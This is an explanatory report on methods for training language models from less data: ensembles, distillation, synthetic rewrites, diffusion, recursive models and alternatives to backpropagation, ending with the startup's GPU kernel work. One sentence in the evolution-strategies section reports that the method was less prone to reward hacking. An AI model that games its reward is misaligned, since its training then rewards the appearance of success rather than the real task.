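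### Regularization, ensembles and distillation

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. The baseline already trained on the text repeatedly, and its best loss was 3.75 after tuning its size, learning rate and number of epochs. Making the model larger eventually stopped helping, and a 1.4-billion-parameter version did worse than one with 600 million.

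They first tried much stronger regularization, the general name for methods that discourage overfitting. With weight decay, each training step also pulls every parameter slightly toward zero:

θ becomes θ − η × (∂L/∂θ + λ × θ)

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern in thousands of documents does this constantly, while an odd phrase in one document does it once per epoch, so the model is more likely to learn the pattern than to memorize the phrase.

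Laboratories usually set the weight decay, λ, to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. With that setting, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the baseline. An infinitely large model would reach 2.29 times, if the curve holds that far.

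Kim and colleagues did better with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different document order, and averaged their predictions. Averaging helps in part because the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The paper also cites a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that data often contains several clues to the right answer, and a single model tends to learn one and neglect the rest. Separately trained models learn different clues, so together they use more of the data.

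An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the best loss that the curve predicts for a single model of any size. The best ensembles used models trained for twice as many epochs, and with half the weight decay, as was best for a single model. This made each model overfit more, but the ensemble performed better.

Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the baseline. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, so 3.75 is the better guide to what someone could build.

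Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of this by training one small model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, and trained a student on a mixture of that text and the original. The student had 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for an ordinary model of the student's size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

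Distillation works because a real document contains only one continuation of each sentence, while the ensemble can produce many plausible ones. A student even improved on a single teacher of its own size. It avoided model collapse, in which models get worse by training on model output, because it also trained on the original human text.

The same paper reports a much larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, on mathematical text. Kim and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on 4 billion tokens of this text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens.

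That baseline was weak, though, because it used default settings. On the 4-billion-token sample, better settings and repeated epochs raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Tuning the full run the same way would probably have raised its score and lowered the ratio. Also, Llama 3.2 had already learned from a vast amount of other text.

### Getting a model to rewrite the text

Several of the same Stanford researchers then tried giving the model more versions of each document. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens of web text. They used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite every document 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the originals and the rewrites was 1.48 times as data-efficient as a well-regularized one trained only on the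 originals.

Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the gain to 1.64. The best method, which reached 1.80, was to cut each document into pieces and insert a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next. These long texts let the model train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted.

As in the PleIAs experiment with Wikipedia articles, some of the gain may come from what the rewriting model already knew. Kim and colleagues reply that a student model five times larger gained more from the rewrites, even though its ability was closer to Llama's. That is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but they did not test a rewriting model trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

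### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so every epoch repeats the same exercises. A diffusion language model gets new exercises each epoch because the computer hides a different random fraction of the tokens in a passage, and the model fills in the gaps using the visible tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

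A passage of 2,048 tokens can have gaps in 2^2048 different patterns, so the model practically never trains on the same version twice. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps when text is scarce. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model, trained for 500 epochs, had a lower loss than the best next-token model, trained for 50.

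When Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the repeated-data formula to the diffusion models, they got an R* of about 500 instead of 15. This seems to raise the ceiling from 16 to about 500 times the distinct text, but the ceiling is measured against a diffusion model trained on fresh text, which is a poor baseline. Earlier studies found that in a single epoch, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computing power as next-token models to reach the same loss. Diffusion models outperform next-token models only after a great many repeats.

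The comparison was also unfair to the next-token models. Both they and the diffusion models used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues later found far too weak for repeated data. Hiding random tokens already protects a diffusion model from overfitting, so the low weight decay hurt the next-token models more.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested this explanation directly. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests, mostly of common sense:

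| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8% |
| Next-token prediction with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token prediction with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token prediction with dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens alone gave a next-token model almost all the benefit of diffusion. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal values at each step (10% here), did even better. So the diffusion papers revealed a weakness in how people were training next-token models, but there was a simpler fix. Diffusion might still do better if researchers tuned both kinds of model equally hard.

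Gao and colleagues also write that their diffusion model can beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Taken literally, that is a 12,000-fold gain in data efficiency. But their main results table has no scores for Qwen3, and a few tests of English common sense are a narrow basis for such a comparison. Qwen3's 0.6 billion parameters also had to cover 119 languages, mathematics and code. A model that small probably stops improving on these tests long before 36 trillion tokens of training.

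### BabyLM

Hiding words also works well in the BabyLM contest, whose fourth edition took place in 2026. That edition kept the standard limits of 10 million and 100 million words and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the standard tracks allow ten epochs but don't limit computing power, so entrants can use as large a model as they like.

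The winner of the 2025 language-task ranking for models trained on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-token prediction, or used a form of diffusion.

One 2026 entry, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, shows how hard further progress is. Its models learn how to split words into tokens during training, whereas ordinary models use a split fixed in advance. The better of two such models, trained on 100 million words, scored 78.2% on the grammar test BLiMP, compared with 74.7% for the organizers' baseline, a small version of GPT-2. On EWoK, the test of basic world knowledge, it scored 55.4% and the baseline 54.4%, both little better than guessing.

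The 2024 BabyLM results allow a rough estimate of data efficiency for grammar, though the scores don't measure it directly. Charpentier and Samuel's smaller model roughly matched OpenAI's original GPT-2 on BLiMP after training on several hundred times less text. GPT-2 might have reached that score with much less text than it was given, which would make the true gain smaller. Models' world knowledge has not improved comparably, probably because no method can teach a model facts that are missing from its 100 million words of training text.

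### NanoGPT Slowrun

NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest that Q Labs, a small AI research company, started in February 2026. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The name is a play on speedruns, in which programmers compete to train a small model as quickly as possible with as much text as they want. Q Labs (2026) set three tracks with limits of 15 minutes, one hour and two hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. A fourth track is almost unlimited, with an initial ceiling of 64 chips for a week.

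On the one-hour track, 19 improvements between February 26 and April 26 brought the loss down from 3.402 to 3.195. Most were small. Entrants reshuffled the text for every epoch, ran some of the model's layers several times, or averaged the parameters from late in training. Together, the improvements made a single model trained for an hour better than Q Labs' first ensemble of eight models, which had taken nearly seven hours and reached 3.264.

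The unlimited track shows what ensembles can add. Training each model partly to imitate the one before it cut the loss from 3.166 to 3.126 in early March. By April 23 the record was 3.001, set by a run that took 68 hours on four machines. At the $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier for Chinchilla, that run would cost about $5,400. It used roughly 27,000 times as much computing as one epoch of nanochat, the openly available training program the contest builds on.

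Nanochat is also the baseline for the contest's data-efficiency figures. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that ten models totaling 18 billion parameters had matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by building an ensemble with less compute. It saves many copies of the model from a few long runs instead of training every model from scratch. The size of the training steps rises and falls in cycles of two epochs. Large steps move the parameters somewhere new and small ones let them settle, so *q0* saves a copy at the end of each cycle. Each copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. A short calculation on text that none of the copies trained on then sets each copy's weight in the average.

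With 256 total training epochs, eight separately trained models were about 10 times as data-efficient as nanochat, and the new method was about 12 times as data-efficient. Increasing the total to 960 epochs raised the new method's figure only to 12.9. Averaged over three benchmarks of science questions and physical common sense, the gain was 16-fold. The best version of the 256-epoch ensemble combines 128 copies, so it needs 128 times as much computing as a single copy for every token it generates. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model but did not do so.

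### How far the gains go

The table lists each gain and how many times larger it would have to be to reach 100,000, the low end of the company's range.

| Method | Data | Baseline | Gain | Further gain needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | Any amount, by formula | One epoch | 3.7 | 27,000 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Unlimited epochs | Any amount, by formula | One epoch | 16 at most | 6,300 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
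| Strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | Tuned, many epochs | 2.09 | 48,000 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| The same with five models | 200 million tokens | Tuned, many epochs | 3.75 | 27,000 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| The same with no limit on size or number | 200 million tokens, extrapolated | Tuned, many epochs | 5.17 | 19,000 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| Ensemble for mathematics | 4 billion tokens, after ordinary pretraining | Default settings | 17.5 | 5,700 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
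| Rewritten documents | 200 million tokens and an outside model | Strong weight decay | 1.80 | 56,000 | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| Diffusion | 3 billion tokens | Next-token model with dropout | None | 100,000 | Gao and colleagues |
| Ensemble of saved copies, by loss | 100 million tokens | Nanochat | 12.9 | 7,800 | Mandal and colleagues |
| The same, by benchmarks | 100 million tokens | Nanochat | 16 | 6,300 | Mandal and colleagues |
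| BabyLM, grammar only | 10 million words | GPT-2 | Several hundred | A few hundred | Charpentier and Samuel |

The 100,000 target hardly applies to the last row, because the gap for grammar is already small.

Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the total, because some of them overlap. By the 2023 formula, sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times as much as one. Multiplying that by the 5.17 from regularization and ensembles gives 54 times, but the best Slowrun result is 12.9 times, even though entries combine all three methods. Part of the reason is that weight decay helps largely by letting a large model repeat its text safely, which the formula already assumes it can do.

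Other gains do seem to multiply. When Kim and colleagues ensembled models trained on rewritten documents, the loss they projected for an unlimited number of models was at least 0.12 lower than with the original text alone. On the data curve from the 2025 paper, that improvement is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much data, nearly the same gain that rewriting gave a single model. Ensembling students that had each learned from a teacher of the same size brought no such benefit. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that this kind of distillation already implicitly combines two models.

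Even the most generous product, 16 × 5.17 × 1.80, is about 150. Going from Slowrun's 12.9 to 100,000 would take thirteen more doublings. If the real gap for most language skills is about 3,000, closing it would take eight.

It is still unclear whether the gains hold at the scale of the leading models. Kim and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage stayed at about fivefold. That is encouraging, but DeepSeek's larger model was trained on 20,000 times as much text.

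Computing power would also become an obstacle. Each model in the five-model ensemble had seven parameters per token of text. At that ratio, 33 trillion tokens would require five models of 230 trillion parameters each. Training them for 16 epochs would take about 3.7 × 10^30 operations, about 3,700 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the computing power of training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, reaching that scale would take about nine years. A leading laboratory could use a scaled-down version of the recipe sooner, with a smaller gain.

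The methods are more practical for small datasets. The 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali text are not far beyond the amounts Kim and colleagues tested. The full five-model recipe would cost about $100,000 in chip time, forty times as much as the original Arkios training run. If the 3.75-fold gain carried over, the public text would be equivalent to nearly 16 billion tokens, more Nepali text than anyone can currently collect.

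## What might replace today's way of training?

Flapping Airplanes has said more about what it wants to change than about how, and its founders have declined to describe their algorithms. The Decoder lists new loss functions, perhaps the end of gradient descent, and some "weird, new ideas" as possible changes. The founders have also mentioned sparse learning, which usually means that only a small part of a network is active, or changes, for any one example. Their investors are no more specific. Index Ventures writes that there may be "entirely new learning paradigms still waiting to be discovered", and GV writes that the company wants new approaches as well as larger clusters.

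In a February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, Smith called the brain an "existence proof" that other learning algorithms are possible. But he expected the best method for chips to differ from both the brain and today's models, because a chip can do a vast number of operations in the time a neuron takes to fire, about a millisecond.

Other researchers have published many possible replacements. The ones below illustrate what a new method could look like and how far each has progressed, though there is no public evidence that Flapping Airplanes uses any of them.

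### How backpropagation assigns credit

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a slight increase in it would change the loss. Working this out for every parameter is called credit assignment. Testing the parameters one at a time would take billions of predictions for a single training step, but backpropagation computes all these effects in one backward pass through the network.

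Suppose a tiny network has two parameters in a row. It multiplies its input, 2, by the first parameter, 0.5, to get 1. It then multiplies that by the second parameter, 3, to get an output of 3. The right answer is 2, so the error is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The effect of each parameter on the loss is:

second parameter: error × value coming in = 1 × 1 = 1

first parameter: error × second parameter × input = 1 × 3 × 2 = 6

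The first parameter affects the output through the second, so the calculation has to include the second parameter's value. In a deep network, the calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, reusing earlier results.

Neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this, mainly because of that middle factor. To adjust one connection correctly, the brain would need to know the strength of other connections further along the path. Signals normally travel one way along a nerve fiber, so the brain would need a second set of fibers running backward with matching strengths. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, made a similar objection in 1989. Timing is also a problem, because a computer stores every intermediate value until the backward sweep reaches it, whereas a brain has to keep seeing and acting while it learns.

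Some researchers think the brain might learn through something like backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward connections, which normally match the forward ones, with random connections. Small networks still learned, because the forward connections gradually adjusted to make the random feedback useful. In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that the brain might approximate backpropagation by using feedback to slightly change neurons' activity.

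### New loss functions

A laboratory could keep backpropagation but change the loss function. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone argues that evolution gave the brain many specialized loss functions, whereas a language model has only next-token prediction. He distinguishes a part of the brain that learns from a part that steers the learning, and wants large projects to map the brain's wiring and find out how both parts work. His argument fits Zador's point about the genome, because a loss function can be short enough for the genome to encode.

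Saying that the brain has better loss functions is much easier than writing one. One of the published attempts for language models is a modest change that has worked fairly well. In 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of just the next one. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than an ordinary model trained on the same data. That is a real gain in data efficiency, but far less than a thousand-fold.

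### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is the best-known attempt to replace backpropagation with a local rule, in which each connection changes using only information available at its two ends. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next. During training, the computer fixes the input and the correct output and lets the activity in between settle until the prediction errors are as small as possible. It then changes each connection in proportion to the remaining error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other.

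This can produce different learning from backpropagation, as Yuhang Song, Beren Millidge and colleagues (2024) illustrated with a bear fishing in a river. Seeing the river makes the bear expect to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it still smells the fish. Backpropagation traces the missing sound back to the link between seeing the river and both expectations, and weakens that link. The bear then expects less smell next time too, even though it smelled the salmon as expected.

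The smallest version of this network has one hidden value, h, which the sight of the river sets to 1. From h, one connection predicts sound and another predicts smell, and all three connections start at a strength of 1. With the sound fixed at 0 and the smell at 1, predictive coding first chooses h to minimize

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

which gives h = 2/3. At that value the network would predict too little smell, so the rule strengthens the connection from h to smell while weakening the other two. The table shows the expectations after one training step, with step sizes chosen so that both methods learn equally much about the sound.

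| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| After predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Correct | 0 | 1 |

In the bear example, predictive coding disrupts existing knowledge about a third as much as backpropagation does. A system that forgets less each time it learns something new needs less retraining on old material, so it could plausibly learn from less data. Song and colleagues found that small networks trained with predictive coding learned better than those trained with backpropagation when examples were few, when they arrived one at a time, and when the task kept changing.

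Predictive coding has been difficult to scale to larger networks. Luca Pinchetti and colleagues (2024) found that it came within about a percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy at classifying small photographs when the network had only a few layers, but fell behind as they added more. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti, El Mehdi Achour and Christopher Buckley found a setup that let them train networks of up to 128 layers. Its accuracy on simple image classification was competitive with gradient descent, but the tests didn't show that the deep networks need less data. The network also needs many rounds of calculation to settle on each example, so training is usually slower on ordinary chips.

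### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies don't trace errors back through the network at all. The computer makes many copies of a model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores how well every copy does. It then moves the original parameters toward the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

θ becomes θ + α × (average of score × noise over all the copies)

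Here α sets the step size. The method needs only predictions and scores, so it can train networks for which derivatives are useless or don't exist. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to compare a model's direct answer with a separate answer about that answer. Ordinary training treats the two answers as unrelated examples, so backpropagation has no path between them.

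However, each copy returns only one number, whereas a backward sweep returns one for every parameter. Researchers long assumed this made the method hopeless for large models. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters by simplifying the noise. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, full noise needs 16.8 million random numbers. They instead multiply a random column by a random row, which takes only 8,192. The noise in each copy is cruder, but averaging over many copies makes up for most of the loss.

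They used this to pretrain a small language model without backpropagation. The model had six layers, predicted text one character at a time and did all its arithmetic in 8-bit whole numbers. Every training step used 16 passages of text, while the number of copies ranged from two to 1,048,576. The loss fell as the number of copies grew, reaching 3.40 bits per byte with the most copies. A similarly sized Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained by backpropagation with the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58. The run with the most copies took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer's.

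The baseline in this comparison was weak, although the result looks like the trade Flapping Airplanes wants, which is to use more computing power and less data. Sarkar and colleagues trained the Transformer with plain gradient descent, but Transformers learn much better with Adam, a refined version that nearly every laboratory uses. The two models also had different designs, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. Both models performed poorly by normal standards. An ordinary zip program compresses Wikipedia text to about 2.9 bits per byte without any training, and the small models in Chai and Xiong's experiments on repeated text got close to one bit per byte.

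There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Sarkar and colleagues prove that in very large models, the average update becomes the same as the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough. The noise must shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 1/31,600 for a billion parameters. In that range, an evolution strategy does gradient descent with more computation, and there is no reason to expect it to learn more from each token. Any advantage would have to come from larger noise, which favors parameter values whose neighbors also perform well, or from networks that gradient descent can't train.

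For adapting a model that already exists, the results are stronger. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies at a time to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared the method with the two usual forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO:

| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
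|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Reinforcement learning had the advantage of being tuned separately for each model, while the evolution strategy used the same settings throughout. Qiu and colleagues also found the evolution strategy more sample-efficient and less likely to hack its reward. But it was only more efficient than reinforcement learning, which needs a great many attempts, and every model in the table had already learned from trillions of tokens by backpropagation. Thirty copies are enough, probably because pretraining leaves a model close to many sets of weights that solve the puzzle, so random steps often help. That wouldn't be true of a model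 starting from nothing, and very small populations did badly in the pretraining experiment.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In the same training time, Sarkar and colleagues reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO, but they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model of a type that suits their method. With Qwen models, they only matched GRPO.

### Fast and slow memory

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterward Molaison could barely form new memories of facts or events, but he kept many from years before the operation, so those older memories evidently didn't depend on the hippocampus.

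James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain needs two memory systems because a single network can't learn quickly without losing what it learned earlier. They trained a network on facts about living things, including that birds fly, and then taught it about penguins. It learned fast when they trained it on penguins alone, but it lost much of what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins in with the old examples prevented this loss but slowed the learning. In their theory, the hippocampus records an event at once, then replays it many times during rest. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns gradually from these replays mixed with replays of other events.

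This could matter for data efficiency because the learner needs to experience the event only once and then repeats it internally. DeepMind borrowed the idea for its 2015 Atari-playing program, which stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it.

Recent language models use two learning speeds more often than they use replay. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025) built a model called Hope, in which some parts change with nearly every passage the model reads and others change rarely. Trained on 100 billion tokens with 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged about 57% on a set of common-sense and reasoning tests, compared with 52% for a Transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. However, Behrouz's team also ran the baseline, and an earlier model of theirs with a fast memory had already scored almost as high as Hope. Hope's fast parts also learn by gradient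 descent, so the design changes when and where gradient descent happens but doesn't replace it.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to reduce the forgetting with a form of sparse learning. Their model contains a large table of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that it uses much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Learning the facts this way lowered its score on an older set of general questions by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the parameters and 71% when they used a popular method that trains a small add-on. Neither alternative taught the model more of the new facts.

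The experiment measured how much the model retained, which gives little evidence of how few examples it needs to learn something new. Less forgetting could still reduce the data needed over a long period of use, because nobody would have to retrain the model on old material each time it learned something. This would be most useful for continual learning, which is also one of Core Automation's aims.

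### Small recursive models

The clearest gains in learning from small datasets come from networks that go over a problem many times before answering. In 2025 the start-up Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters and a brain-inspired design with two linked parts, one fast and one slow. It learned each kind of puzzle from about a thousand examples. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, then replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network.

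Her Tiny Recursive Model keeps track of three things: the puzzle, its current answer, and working notes stored as numbers. It revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It does this three times in each round and can run up to 16 rounds. Training scores the answer after every round, so the network learns to improve an imperfect answer instead of getting everything right in one pass. Each round performs 42 layers of calculation, although the network has only two layers of trained parameters.

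A version of the recursive model with 5 million parameters, trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, solved 87% of more than 400,000 new ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had solved 55%. An ordinary network with 27 million parameters, trained on the same puzzles but giving its answer in one pass, solved none. A slightly larger version of the recursive model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the ARC Prize Foundation's first set of visual puzzles, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

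These networks do learn more from the same data, but they train on more than "a thousand puzzles" suggests. Jolicoeur-Martineau turned each Sudoku into about a thousand variants by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns. The variants teach the network that such changes don't matter, which a person would see at once or work out from the rules. Training then went through the puzzles tens of thousands of times. For ARC, the networks also trained on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, so they need more training before they can attempt a puzzle with new rules.

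The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's brain-inspired design contributes little to its score on ARC. When the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the model's two linked parts with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the Transformer came within about five percentage points of the original score. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more. Both recursive models are trained with backpropagation, so they are evidence that a better design can reduce the data a model needs without replacing gradient descent.

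This kind of repeated refinement is hard to extend to language. A network can make steady progress on a Sudoku by checking rows and columns, because the puzzle has one right answer, but a web page has no such answer to work toward. NanoGPT Slowrun entrants tried a milder version, running some layers several times, and it was one of many small improvements.

### The record of brain-inspired AI

Alternatives to backpropagation have often failed, which is a risk for anyone funding a search for new ones. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, tested several biologically motivated methods. On handwritten digits, the methods did nearly as well as backpropagation. On ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the best of them, the random-feedback method, classified 7% correctly. Backpropagation classified 29% correctly with the same network and 36%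 with a better one.

Ideas from the brain have done well in AI mainly when researchers kept backpropagation as the training method. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for a decade, copy the way cells in the visual cortex each respond to a small patch of the scene, but they are trained with backpropagation. DeepMind's replay memory, another idea from the brain, was also used with backpropagation.

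Most of this research, though, wasn't trying to learn from less data. Neuroscientists wanted to know whether a brain could do something like backpropagation, so they counted matching backpropagation's performance as success. Others wanted to save energy. Stanciuc mentions Flourish, a start-up run by Thomas Reardon, co-creator of Internet Explorer, which was reportedly raising about $500 million in May for brain-inspired AI that uses less power. A typical experiment in either field trains on the whole dataset for many epochs and reports the final accuracy. That wouldn't reveal a method that learns faster from the first hundred examples and then levels off.

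There is still little evidence that substitutes for backpropagation can learn from less data. Song and colleagues tested learning from few examples and got encouraging results, but only in small networks. The more closely a substitute imitates backpropagation, the less reason there is to expect it to need less data. Predictive coding approaches backpropagation when the errors are small, and evolution strategies approach it when the noise is small. To use less data than gradient descent, a method has to differ from it in some way that helps.

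Hinton has suggested that the difference may lie in how many connections the brain has relative to the experience that trains them. A person has roughly 10^14 connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds. A 13-year-old who has taken in 133 million tokens has about 750,000 connections for each one, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. Many of the brain's connections have nothing to do with language, but even allowing for that, its learning rule evolved for conditions in which hardly anyone has tested backpropagation. The closest tests are the heavily regularized ensembles with seven parameters per token, which did gain from the extra size.

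In 2023, however, Hinton thought backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because language models store far more knowledge than any person does, using perhaps a hundredth as many connections. Both views can be right if backpropagation is better at packing a lot of data into few connections and the brain's method is better at learning a lot from little data.

The founders told TechCrunch that radical ideas are cheaper to test than small improvements. A laboratory may have to train a large model to learn whether a 2% gain is real, but a radical idea that doesn't work will usually fail in a small model. This is true of many ideas, but small tests can mislead in both directions. Training with random feedback looked fine on handwritten digits but failed on photographs. Predicting several tokens at once made Gloeckle's smallest models worse but improved larger ones,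 so a laboratory that tested it only on the smallest models would have wrongly rejected it.

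## What has the company built so far?

Flapping Airplanes' main public work so far is software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. In October 2026 it announced the Kittens Virtual Machine, a program that stays running on a GPU and packs several jobs onto it together.

The founders had practical reasons to start with GPU software, although it is an odd first result for a laboratory devoted to data efficiency. TBPN Digest reported in January that Smith suspects data-efficient models may be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, so the laboratory may need more from each chip to afford them. Faster software also lets the laboratory run more experiments for the same money. Ben Spector already knew how to write it because he had worked on GPU software at Stanford.

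Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, a conference tutorial, gives a simple formula for how this work relates to better learning methods:

intelligence per dollar = intelligence per operation × operations per dollar

Better algorithms and data raise the intelligence per operation, and better use of the hardware raises the operations per dollar. The two multiply, so a method that learns ten times as much per operation but runs at a tenth of the speed yields no more intelligence per dollar. GPU software by itself improves only the operations per dollar.

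### Where a GPU loses time

Nvidia's H100 chip contains 132 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors. Each has about a fifth of a megabyte of fast memory for a program to use, while the model's parameters are stored in the chip's 80-gigabyte main memory. A processor must fetch a parameter before calculating with it, and the main memory delivers at most 3.35 terabytes a second.

The smallest Llama 3.2 model has 1.24 billion parameters, which take up 2.48 gigabytes. The chip has to load all of them to produce one token, which takes at least 740 microseconds. The arithmetic would take only about 6 microseconds at the speed assumed earlier for Chinchilla's training. When the model generates text for a single user, its speed therefore depends almost entirely on how steadily the chip can load parameters.

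A GPU runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* (Finn, 2026) uses the example of a kernel that adds two lists of about a million numbers. It runs 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread adds one pair. On an H100, reading both lists and writing the result would take about 3.8 microseconds at full memory speed. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues report in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, a post from Ré's group at Stanford, that they measured about 2.1 microseconds to launch any kernel. For a job this small, the launch increases the total time by more than half.

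The chip also loses time waiting, because a kernel normally can't start until every block of the previous one has finished. Suppose a kernel has 512 blocks and the chip has 148 processors, like Nvidia's newer B200, with each processor taking one block at a time. Three full rounds complete 444 blocks, and the last 68 need a fourth round in which 80 processors sit idle. Once the next kernel starts, it has to wait for its first parameters to arrive.

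Standard software runs the small Llama model as about a hundred kernels, seven for each of its 16 layers. The table shows how much speed the model would lose at different delays per kernel. CUDA graphs, in the second row, are an Nvidia feature that records a series of kernel launches and replays it.

| Delay per kernel | Total delay | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 740 microseconds | 1,350 |
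| 1.3 microseconds (launch with CUDA graphs) | 146 microseconds | 886 microseconds | 1,130 |
| 2.1 microseconds (ordinary launch) | 235 microseconds | 975 microseconds | 1,030 |
| 5 microseconds (launch and waiting) | 560 microseconds | 1,300 microseconds | 770 |

Spector and colleagues call five microseconds optimistic. Even so, the chip would spend 43% of its time not loading parameters.

### The Stanford work

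In 2024 Ben Spector, Simran Arora and others in Ré's group released ThunderKittens, a library for writing fast GPU kernels. Programmers use it to handle numbers in small square tiles, which suit the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits. For matrix multiplication and standard attention (the step in which a model relates tokens to one another), its kernels roughly matched the best available, which other engineers had spent years tuning. They were up to 8 times as fast as the best existing kernels for state-space models and up to 14 times as fast for linear attention, two less common alternatives to standard attention.

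The group then built megakernels, single GPU programs that each do the work of many kernels. The first, in May 2025, ran the small Llama model's whole forward pass, the calculation that predicts the next token. It used 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth, while the popular programs vLLM and SGLang used at most half. It finished each pass in under a millisecond, running over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM.

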